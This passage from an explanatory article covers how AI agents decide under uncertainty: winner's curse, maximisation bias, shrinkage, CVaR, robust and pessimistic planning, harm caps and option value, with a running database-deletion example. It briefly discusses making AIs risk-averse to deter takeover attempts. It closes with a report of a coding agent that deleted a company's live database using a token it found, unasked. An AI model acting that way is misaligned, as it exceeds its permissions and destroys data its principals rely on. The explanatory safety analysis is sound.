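The agent therefore expects 0.85 from its choice and gets 0. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, to 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for a hundred. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) for N options. The overestimate is also proportional to the size of the errors. If an agent compares a hundred worthless actions and its estimates have errors of $1,000, the highest estimate will be about $2,500.

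The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for the first case.

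*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on driving, gives a short proof that an agent choosing the option with the highest estimate will not, on average, underestimate that option's value. The proof applies to any fixed set of options, whatever their true values, and assumes that the estimate for the best option, A, is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is always at least as high as A's, so on average it is at least A's true value. The chosen option's true value is at most A's, so the average overestimate is at least as large as the average loss from not choosing A.

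Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small test. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on fresh questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the test had 256. They also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, on sorting bank customers' queries. With 16 test questions, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

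### Maximisation bias in learning and planning

The curse affects agents that learn action values from experience. In Q-learning, an agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This term is the highest of several uncertain estimates, so it is too high on average. The result is called maximisation bias.

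The bias can build up, because the estimate for one state becomes part of the estimate for the state before it. Suppose every state offers three equally good actions, and errors with a standard deviation of 1 persist. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the average overestimate b settles where b = 0.95 × (b + 0.85), which is about 16. Real agents usually overestimate by less, because more data normally shrinks the errors. The bias affects the agent's choice only when it differs between actions. It is largest for actions leading to states with many poorly understood options, so the agent may choose those actions over better ones.

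Planners that search a learned model have the same problem. They compare many candidate plans, and the model's errors tend to be largest for plans unlike those in its training data. The plan with the highest predicted value is often one of these, and a more thorough search only makes the planner more likely to find it.

Qu and colleagues also prove that the loss from choosing the wrong plan is at most the model's error for the chosen plan minus its error for the best plan. If the model overestimates the chosen plan's value by 3 and the best plan's by 1, the agent loses at most 2. An error common to both plans cancels out, and errors for other plans do not affect this limit. The model therefore mainly needs to be accurate for good plans and for plans that its errors make look good.

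In the database example, deleting immediately is the option most likely to be ranked highest by mistake, because an error in the estimated probability that the database is live changes its estimated value far more than any other option's.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes the values that such options usually have. If the prior is bell-shaped with mean m and variance v, and the estimate x has an error variance of e, the corrected value is

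m + (x − m) × v / (v + e)

The fraction is the weight that the estimate deserves. It is close to 1 if the estimate is precise and close to 0 if it is mostly noise. Suppose an agent has two options, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Option | Estimate | Error variance | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 9 | 1/10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1/1.25 | 0.48 |

Option A looked four times as good as B, but after the correction the agent should take B. There is still about a 41% chance that A is actually better.

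An unbiased estimate is right on average across all the estimates that an option of a given value might receive. Shrinking removes the curse because it makes the corrected value right on average across all the options that receive a given estimate, which is what an agent needs. Among options like A with an estimate of 2.5, the average true value is 0.25. If the prior is correct, the corrected value is still right on average after the agent picks the option with the highest one.

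If all the estimates have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged. It can still change the decision when one alternative, such as doing nothing, has a known value.

The result depends on the prior. If the prior's variance in the example were above about 2.5 instead of 1, option A would win, because an unusually good option would be more plausible. Agents usually have to estimate the prior from past cases. Hu and Tang estimated it from the spread of earlier candidates' scores, which in one check cut the average overestimate of the winners' advantage over the other candidates from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. Across complete runs, shrinking removed most of the average overestimate, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings. Some of the error was common to all the candidates, so comparing them could not reveal it.

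A bell curve also describes rare disasters poorly, so in the database example it makes more sense to shrink the probability. Suppose the agent has records of 150 similar databases, none of them live. The raw estimate of the risk is 0%, which would make deleting worth $100 and asking $80. But suppose the agent also estimates a 2% risk from experience with databases in general, and gives that estimate as much weight as 50 observations, one of them live. The combined estimate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Deleting is then worth about −$150, and asking is worth $79.50.

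### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Another way to correct the overestimate is to choose an option with one set of data and score it with another. If three options each have a true value of 0 and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate, a second, independent estimate of that option will still be 0 on average. The second estimate had no part in the choice, so its error is as likely to be negative as positive.

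Double Q-learning applies this to action values. The agent keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experiences. It uses one set to select the best action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. This can make the result slightly too low, because the selected action is sometimes not the best. The method also doesn't remove errors common to both sets, such as those caused by a danger missing from all the experiences.

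Researchers with only one set of test data can split it repeatedly, a method called cross-fitting. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses it to check whether a program for improving prompts had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. The test picks the best of 5 to 17 candidates on half of the data, compares it with the returned prompt on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the differences over 200 random splits. The average difference was −0.001, so discarding the other candidates had lost essentially nothing.

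Correcting a score doesn't by itself improve the choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) points out that an honest evaluation of a policy learned from past data may show that the policy is useless without providing a better one. Splitting the data between choosing and evaluating also leaves less of it for choosing.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the system never used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But choosing a new version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did not improve the final results. They were on average 1.6 points worse than with simply keeping whichever version scored higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

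### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent can instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, often a multiple k of its standard deviation. In practice, designers often use the spread of an ensemble's estimates as the standard deviation. With k = 1, option A from the table above scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and option B scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the agent takes B. With k = 0.5, the scores are 1.0 and 0.35, so it takes A. The choice switches at k = 0.76, and the designer can't determine which k to use from the estimates alone.

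A penalty always lowers the value of an uncertain option, while shrinking moves it towards the prior. An option with an estimate of −1 and an error variance of 9 shrinks to −0.1, but with k = 1 the penalty lowers it to −4. An agent that uses the penalty therefore tends to avoid actions it does not understand, which is reasonable if unfamiliar actions may be disastrous. But if all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake, their estimates agree, and the penalty is small even when the error is large.

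Qu and colleagues object that penalties keep the agent close to its data. If the data comes from competent but ordinary drivers, the agent gives up any improvement that requires driving differently from them. Bastani and colleagues derive a similar trade-off in their setting, where the policy with the best chance of showing a statistically significant improvement stays close to the policy that collected the data. Increasing the expected gain beyond that policy's always weakens the statistical evidence that the gain is real.

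An agent can avoid this trade-off only by gathering data about unfamiliar actions. For a self-driving car, that includes data about collisions, which nobody can collect on public roads.

### Staging the failures

SAFER, a driving system by Qu and colleagues, widens the coverage of a world model by adding failures that other drivers make in a simulator. These drivers were 13 versions of one driving program, saved at different stages of training, so some drove badly and others fairly well. Qu and colleagues also added random errors to the controls and scripted two mistakes: staying stopped when the road is clear, and braking late for a hazard. The late braking began only if the car could still stop in time.

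A trained driving program served as the expert, labelling every situation with the action it would have taken and how good the situation was. This let the world model learn the consequences of mistakes and a separate part of the system learn how to recover from them. The first dataset contained about 22 million steps and 30,000 collisions.

A model trained on recorded driving may also wrongly learn that braking predicts a crash, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. Qu and colleagues penalised the model's collision predictor whenever it predicted a higher risk for the same manoeuvre with more braking.

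When driving, the system compares 270 candidate plans every tenth of a second, each covering the next 1.6 seconds. It scores each plan by predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted collision risk. Because the penalty depends on expected harm rather than disagreement among models, it does not by itself discourage unfamiliar plans. The system then drives in the simulator for another million steps and updates its world model with the results.

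Qu and colleagues tested each version on 76 routes in CARLA, three times per route. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other violations:

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert, without planning | 0.65 | 38.6% | 19.5 |
| Planning, without a collision penalty | 0.62 | 38.2% | 20.6 |
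| With the collision penalty | 0.70 | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| After updating on its own driving | 0.77 | 57.5% | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more pedestrian failures | 0.80 | 61.8% | 5.5 |

Planning alone did not clearly improve on imitation. Updating the world model helped in the towns where the system had driven during the update, but not in the two towns that contributed no training data.

Every version in the table learned from staged failures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of those failures. The last row comes closest to doing so, because it adds 6.5 million steps of new data, including scripted pedestrians who step in front of the car. With this data, the car collided less often but got stuck more often, and the rise in the overall score was small enough to be chance.

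DreamerV3, which learns a policy inside a world model, scored 0.82 when trained on the same data, statistically indistinguishable from SAFER. Another method trained on that data, which plans with a world model, scored only 0.43. A method can evidently learn to drive well from this data without SAFER's planner, but training on the data doesn't guarantee good driving.

In a second simulator, MetaDrive, SAFER earned the highest reward of the methods compared, but it crashed more often than CurricuVLM, a method that trains on generated dangerous scenarios. SAFER crashed in 18.6% of ordinary scenarios and 31.4% of deliberately dangerous ones, compared with 16.0% and 25.1% for CurricuVLM. All of these results come from simulators, and in CARLA the system received an exact overhead map of the road and the traffic instead of camera images. Qu and colleagues suggest testing on a proving ground with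 a safety driver as a next step.

SAFER's collisions show how selection can make a risk estimate unreliable. On recorded collisions from the training data, the collision predictor gave a probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases during the last second before impact. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 checks of safe driving. But when the final system was driving, it had 47 collisions with vehicles and 20 with pedestrians while moving. The predicted probability exceeded 50% in the last 1.6 seconds before only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian collisions.

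Part of this drop may occur because the predictor was trained on the recorded collisions but not on these. But the planner also rejects plans with a high predicted risk, so most of the remaining collisions are ones the predictor missed. A low predicted risk is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a plan the planner has selected than for one picked at random.

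## Choosing a rule for weighing good and bad outcomes

After correcting its estimates, an agent still has to compare actions that go well and badly in different proportions. One action may nearly always succeed but occasionally end in disaster, while another brings a modest result every time. The database example has so far used the average result, but there are other rules. The table applies six of them, with results in dollars and a 2% chance that the database is live:

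| Rule | What the agent compares | Delete now | Do nothing | Back up, then delete | Ask a person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average result | −902 | 0 | +48 | +78 | Ask |
| Expected utility | Average with extra weight on large losses | −13,708 | 0 | +47 | +78 | Ask |
| CVaR | Average of the worst 5% | −19,940 | 0 | −370 | +40 | Ask |
| Worst case | Worst result | −50,000 | 0 | −1,030 | −20 | Do nothing |
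| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best action in hindsight (lower is better) | 50,000 | 100 | 1,030 | 20 | Ask |
| Harm cap | Average result, if the chance of destroying live data is at most 1% | Not allowed | 0 | +48 | +78 | Ask |

Five of the rules favour asking because it takes little effort and is safe. If nobody is available to answer, expected value, expected utility and the harm cap favour backing up and then deleting, while the other three rules favour doing nothing.

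### Expected value and expected utility

Expected utility does not assume that a loss of $50,000 is exactly 500 times as bad as a loss of $100. The agent first converts each result x into a utility u(x), which measures how much the result matters, and then averages:

EU = Σ p(x) u(x)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's goals rationally. Much of its support comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that people choose as if maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function if they can compare any two gambles, have preferences that do not run in circles, treat no outcome as infinitely good or bad, and keep the same preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

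An agent is risk-averse under this theory if each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−cw), where w is wealth and c sets how risk-averse the agent is. The table uses c = 0.0001 and converts each average utility back into the certain amount that would be equally good. Deleting immediately is then as bad as a certain loss of $13,708. Deletion beats doing nothing only if the chance that the database is live is below about 1 in 15,000, compared with 1 in 500 under expected value.

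Forethought instead wants developers to make AIs risk-averse about their own resources, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky takeover attempt. With c = 0.01, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Too much risk aversion can also be dangerous, because an AI with a much higher c would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* also points out that developers can only afford to train on small stakes, so the risk aversion they train has to carry over to enormous ones.

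A utility function is a poor tool for making an agent mildly cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows why. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich it is. It must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

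### CVaR

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average result over the worst share α of outcomes. If the agent deletes the database at once, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% in which it is live and another 3% in which it is a test copy:

(0.02 × −50,000 + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = −19,940

The general formula, in the form that Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use for rewards, is

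CVaR(Z) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − Z, 0)] / α }

Here Z is the uncertain result and z is a trial cut-off. For deletion, the best cut-off is $100. The result falls $50,100 short of it in 2% of cases, which averages $1,002 over all cases, so the formula again gives 100 − 1,002/0.05 = −19,940.

CVaR also equals the expected value under the most damaging change to the probabilities that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. At 5% the limit is a factor of 20, so the chance of a live database rises from 2% to 40%. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40, the figure in the table. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this interpretation to decisions with many steps. The limit then applies to the sequence as a whole, so the bad outcome cannot become 20 times as likely at every step.

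CVaR at 5% gives the worst outcomes up to 20 times their estimated probability, so it protects an agent that has estimated a risk at a twentieth of its true size. It doesn't protect against an outcome the agent has left out, such as losing last year's accounts because the database was their only archive, since an omitted outcome has an estimated probability of zero and multiplying by 20 doesn't change that.

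The designer also has to choose α, and the decision can depend on it. Asking beats doing nothing only if α is above 2.5%. At 2% or below, CVaR excludes the test-copy case, so asking counts as a certain loss of $20, and would even if a test copy were worth a million dollars.

### Worst case over a set of models

The simplest worst-case rule considers only the worst result of each action. The agent does nothing because asking could cost $20 and doing nothing has no cost, even if the chance that the database is live is one in a billion.

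The worst-case rule can stop an agent from acting even when doing nothing is expensive. Suppose the disk is nearly full and the server will stop tonight, at a cost of $2,000, unless the agent frees some space. Asking whether the database is a test copy gains $80 if it is. If the database is live, the agent has to leave it alone and loses $2,020, including the $20 for the question. Under the rule, the agent still does nothing, because losing $2,000 is better than losing $2,020. It gives up a 98% chance of preventing the shutdown to save $20 in the other 2% of cases.

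A robust Markov decision process is less extreme. The agent considers a set of plausible models, averages over outcomes within each one, and takes the worst of these averages. The value of a state s follows from the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

The set U(s, a) contains every transition probability P that the agent considers plausible for action a in state s. For each action, the agent finds the P that gives the lowest value, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It can solve the equation iteratively, as it would the ordinary formula. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the equation has only one solution and that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity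 Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the first efficient methods.

If a healthy Sam knows only that the chance of staying healthy after a party is between 55% and 85%, the worst case is 55%. Relaxing is better at that value, so Sam should relax, even though partying is better at the middle value of 70%.

The equation assumes that the worst model can differ from one state and action to the next, a property called rectangularity. This can be too pessimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one that leads to a good state with probability p and another that does so with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown and the agent takes the worst case separately for each action, it assumes p = 0 for one and p = 1 for the other, so neither seems able to reach the good state. But p has only one value, so an agent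 that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

An agent can handle this example by choosing one worst model for each state instead of one for each state-action pair. The problem is much harder when the same unknown affects several states. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), no robust Bellman equation with the usual convergence exists for uncertainty sets that link states in this way.

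In the database example, the robust choice depends on the highest probability of a live database that the chosen set contains. If that probability is below 0.04%, the robust choice is to delete at once. If it is between 0.04% and 80%, the robust choice is to ask, and if it is above 80%, the robust choice is to do nothing. The simple worst-case rule corresponds to a set that goes up to 100%.

### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

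Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that robust decision processes need roughly correct probabilities for every state, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. Somebody would have to observe those failures to get the probabilities.

One proposed agent starts with a very large collection of possible world models and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the best worst case across those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. It tends to do this when the mentor might achieve much more than it would, and always does when every option has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible value.

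Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it to avoid that event. For each such event, the collection contains a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can count against this model, so it never loses probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model, so its worst-case prediction for causing the event is always zero reward.

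The guarantee fails with probability at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the doomsday model's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.99999%. An agent this pessimistic also avoids unprecedented good events. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long that takes, and the exact agent requires too much computation to run. The guarantee also covers only events that can be defined from what the agent has observed and done. If a live database looks identical to test copies the agent has deleted before, deleting the live one does not count as unprecedented.

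With a lower β, the pessimistic agent can be more reckless than one that uses plain averages. Suppose the 2% estimate comes from two theories about how the company names its databases. Under the first, which has a 90% probability, a database with this name is never live. Under the second, which has a 10% probability, one in five is live. With β = 85%, the agent keeps only the first theory and deletes the database. With β = 95%, it keeps both theories and asks, because under the second theory deleting is worth −$9,920 and asking is worth $60.

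### Minimax regret

An action's regret is the difference between its result and the best result that any action would have achieved in the same situation. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of max over s of { best value in s − value of a in s }

If the database is a test copy, deleting it would have gained $100 and asking gains $80, so asking has a regret of $20. If it is live, doing nothing would have been best, and asking also has a regret of $20. Doing nothing has a regret of $100 if the database is a test copy, because regret includes missed gains. For this reason, the rule usually leads to less cautious choices than worst-case reasoning. For instance, when a full disk will stop the server, doing nothing has a regret of $2,100, while asking still has a regret of $20.

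*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) extends the minimax regret rule to decisions with many steps, using a Bellman equation for regret. The method is exact when the unknowns in different states are independent, but when those unknowns are linked, better solutions take more computation.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent would never take can change which option it chooses. Suppose the agent could also buy a faster disk, which would gain $100 if the database is live and lose $500 if it is a test copy. The best result for a live database is now $100 instead of $0, so the largest regret for asking rises to $120. The largest regret for doing nothing stays at $100, so the agent switches from asking to doing nothing. The rule also ignores how likely each situation in the set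 is, so a very unlikely one can determine the choice.

### Capping the chance of harm

A harm cap rules out actions before the agent compares the rest:

choose the a with the highest value, subject to P(harm | a) ≤ C

If the reward already includes the $50,000 loss, a 1% cap on risk is redundant here, because the agent would delete at once only if the risk were below 0.04%. The cap matters when the reward omits the loss. An agent rewarded only for freeing space values deletion at $100 in every case. A 1% cap would stop it from deleting at a 2% risk but allow it to delete at 0.9%, where the company would lose $351 on average.

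The right cap therefore depends on the size of the harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly compares two errors that may be equally likely. An agent can easily close a wrongly opened file, but it may be unable to recall an email sent to the wrong person. Small risks also add up over many actions. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 93%.

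That last calculation comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which examines how to apply a cap when the true probability of harm is unknown. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but no one knows which. If even the most worried member puts an action's risk below the cap, the true risk is below it too.

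One way to bound the chance of harm without letting every far-fetched theory block an action is to rank the theories by probability and keep each one that holds at least a share q of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory. If the true theory started with probability w, and q is below δ × w, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if w is 1 in 1,000, a 95% guarantee requires q to be below 1 in 20,000. There is no guarantee if the true theory is not among the candidates.

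In the example with two naming theories, the bound is 20% if q is 10% or less, and zero if q is higher. The average of the theories is 2%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a payout is too high. With a small q, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With q close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the cap on risk was 10% per action.

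The bound also has to hold for the actions the agent selects, because an agent that proposes actions may learn to find ones whose risk is underestimated. Bengio and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem. Similarly, most of SAFER's remaining collisions were ones its predictor had missed.

A fixed cap on risk can block every option when inaction is also dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead limits how much an AI's output raises the log-odds of harm compared with giving no output. This allows for risks that exist anyway, but it treats a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% the same as a rise from 10% to about 18%, because both double the odds.

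### Whether missing knowledge should count for more

Expected value treats known and unknown odds alike, but many people do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, and people seem to prefer bets with known odds.

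For one isolated decision that allows no further checks, it is hard to see why the source of the 2% should matter. It matters more when the agent makes many similar decisions. Suppose it deletes 1,000 databases before it learns any of the results:

| Source of the 2% | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Each database independently has a 2% chance of being live | A loss of about $902,000 |
| The two naming theories | 90%: a gain of $100,000; 10%: a loss of about $9.9 million |

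The average loss is $902,000 in both rows, but in the second row a wrong theory affects every decision at once. An owner who could survive a loss of $1 million but not one of $10 million has good reason to treat the two cases differently. Expected utility or CVaR can reflect this difference only if the agent applies it to the total, because the two cases look the same when each database is assessed separately.

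### Why a risk measure can make plans inconsistent

Suppose an agent looks after a server and gains $100 on 95% of nights. On the other 5%, a disk shows errors, and the agent can either replace it for $50 or try to repair it. Trying to repair it costs nothing 90% of the time and $300 otherwise, which averages $30.

In the afternoon, the agent plans with CVaR at 5%. The worst 5% of nights are those with disk errors. Over those nights, repair averages −30 and replacement −50, so the agent plans to attempt a repair. When an error appears that night, the agent recalculates with the outcomes that are still possible. The worst 5% of repairs all cost $300, so it replaces the disk instead. It has dropped its plan even though it had planned for this error, and it now does worse by its original measure. An agent that maximises expected value does not have this problem, because averaging the averages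 of the branches gives the overall average.

The agent could commit itself to the original plan. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of commitment as one of two main approaches in finance. The agent would then attempt the repair even though, by its own measure that night, not attempting it would be better.

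The other approach is to apply the risk measure step by step, working backwards from the last decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conditions, consistent risk measures must have this form. This makes the plans stable, but the agent no longer controls the CVaR of the total. After two steps, it may be planning for the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or 1 case in 400. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off between objectives that are easy to compute and those that capture what the designer wants.

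Chow and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by making the risk level part of the state. In the disk example, the error uses up the whole 5%, so the level rises to 100% and the agent compares plain averages that night, as planned. They claimed that solving a Bellman equation over states and risk levels would give the best policy, and many later methods built on it.

Hau and colleagues disproved the claim with a small counterexample. CVaR requires the agent to fix its policy before facing the most damaging change to the probabilities. The equation in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing that change, so a policy can look better than it is. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix this. The equation is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and methods that track the total reward so far are unaffected. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of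 Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove by example that sometimes no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

### Whether expected value is enough

Defenders of expected value can argue that an agent should express caution through the values it assigns to outcomes. Once the table includes the $50,000 loss, the plain average already rules out deletion. Further caution can worsen results without any benefit. In tests of CoLaP, the planner that samples several futures, CVaR did slightly worse than the plain average. Expected value and expected utility also keep plans consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists other concerns about the alternatives, including that an agent using them may turn down free information.

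The opposing argument is that the average depends most on the numbers the agent knows least about. Suppose its best estimate of the risk is 0.03%, so that deleting is worth $84.97 and asking $79.97. If the true risk is 2%, deleting is worth −$902. The agent would then have chosen deleting for an expected gain of $5, when it actually does $980 worse on average than asking. Few agents will have enough data to tell these two risks apart.

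Defenders have a good reply to part of this. An agent that doubts its estimate can average over the possibilities. If it gives the 2% figure even a 0.6% chance of being right, the combined risk is above 0.04% and the agent should ask. The agent needs no special rule as long as it includes its doubt, though the measurements of overconfidence suggest that many agents do not.

A danger that appears in none of the agent's models is harder to handle. Expected value, CVaR and minimax regret don't account for it, and neither does a robust decision process if its uncertainty set omits the danger. Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed for this case, but it is only theoretical. In practice, designers can add a margin, for example by requiring the risk to be ten times lower than the break-even point, or restrict what the agent may do. The probabilities don't determine how large the margin or how strict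 the limits should be, so the designer has to judge how much benefit to give up for more caution.

Discounting small probabilities can make an agent less cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tradition, going back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the 18th century, of treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. An agent that rounded every risk below 0.1% to zero would delete a database with a 0.09% chance of being live, even though asking first would be worth about $25 more than deleting it.

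### The attitudes that language models already have

A language model has some attitude to risk even if nobody gives it a rule. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares how models turn an assessment of danger into a decision in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Barkan and colleagues estimated utility functions from the contracts that models accepted, and found that most models were less risk-averse once they were more than $2 down. That would be undesirable in an agent trying to recover from an expensive mistake.

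Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask whose attitude to risk an agent should have when it acts for someone else. Matching the user's attitude is not always safe, because a reckless user can make the agent reckless.

A developer cannot infer an agent's attitude from its choices alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of beliefs and losses can explain the same decision, and therefore asks models for their probabilities separately. An agent that deletes the database instead of asking may believe the risk is below 0.04%, or it may accept the 2% figure and act as if losing the live database would cost less than $1,000. Better evidence about the database would help in the first case, but in the second the developer has to correct the value the agent places on the loss.

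## Judging whether an action can be undone

Rules for weighing outcomes rely on probabilities, which the agent may get wrong. An agent that acts on a wrong probability can fix the mistake if the action can be undone. Otherwise, the mistake stands and the agent also loses choices it would have had later. For example, once it has wrongly deleted a live database, it is too late to back it up or ask whether anyone needs it.

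### Option value

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how it affects decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that waits a year can still build, but it cannot restore the original landscape after building. If it may learn more about the area's value during that year, building now can be a mistake even when the expected benefits exceed the costs.

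Suppose the agent has found evidence that lowers the chance of a live database from 2% to 0.1%. Deleting at once is worth 100 − 50,100 × 0.001, or $49.90, which is better than never deleting. But if an inventory due tomorrow will show which databases are live, the agent can wait and delete the database only if it is a test copy. The expected value of waiting is 0.999 × 100, or $99.90. The $50 difference is the option value of waiting. It would be zero if the agent expected to learn nothing new, or if it could reverse the deletion tomorrow at no cost.

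Checking separately whether an action can be undone helps because real agents often look only a few steps ahead, if they calculate the value of waiting at all. An agent that planned perfectly wouldn't need this check, because the value it calculated for waiting would already include the choices that waiting leaves open. Finding out whether an action can be undone is also often easier than estimating a risk of 0.1%.

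### What a backup is worth

In the database example, a $30 backup reduces the loss from deleting a live database from $50,000 to $1,030, and raises the expected value of deletion from −$902 to +$48. It also makes errors in the agent's risk estimate matter less. If p is the chance that the database is live, backing up and then deleting is worth 70 − 1,100p dollars, which is positive for any p below 6.4%, so this plan would still beat doing nothing if the true risk were three times the agent's 2% estimate. Without the backup, deletion beats doing nothing only if p is below 0.2%.

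These figures assume that the backup survives. If it is on the same disk and is lost with the original, deleting a live database costs $50,030 and the plan's expected value is −$932, which is worse than deleting without a backup. If the agent can restore the backup with probability q, the expected value is −$932 + $980q, so q has to be above 95% for the plan to beat doing nothing.

### The PocketOS deletion

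On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

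Some of this was the agent's misjudgment. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking the volume's identifier or reading Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of its reasoning, but the command did act on the wrong target. The agent also chose deletion as a repair when nobody had asked for one, and used a token it happened to find as though finding it gave permission.

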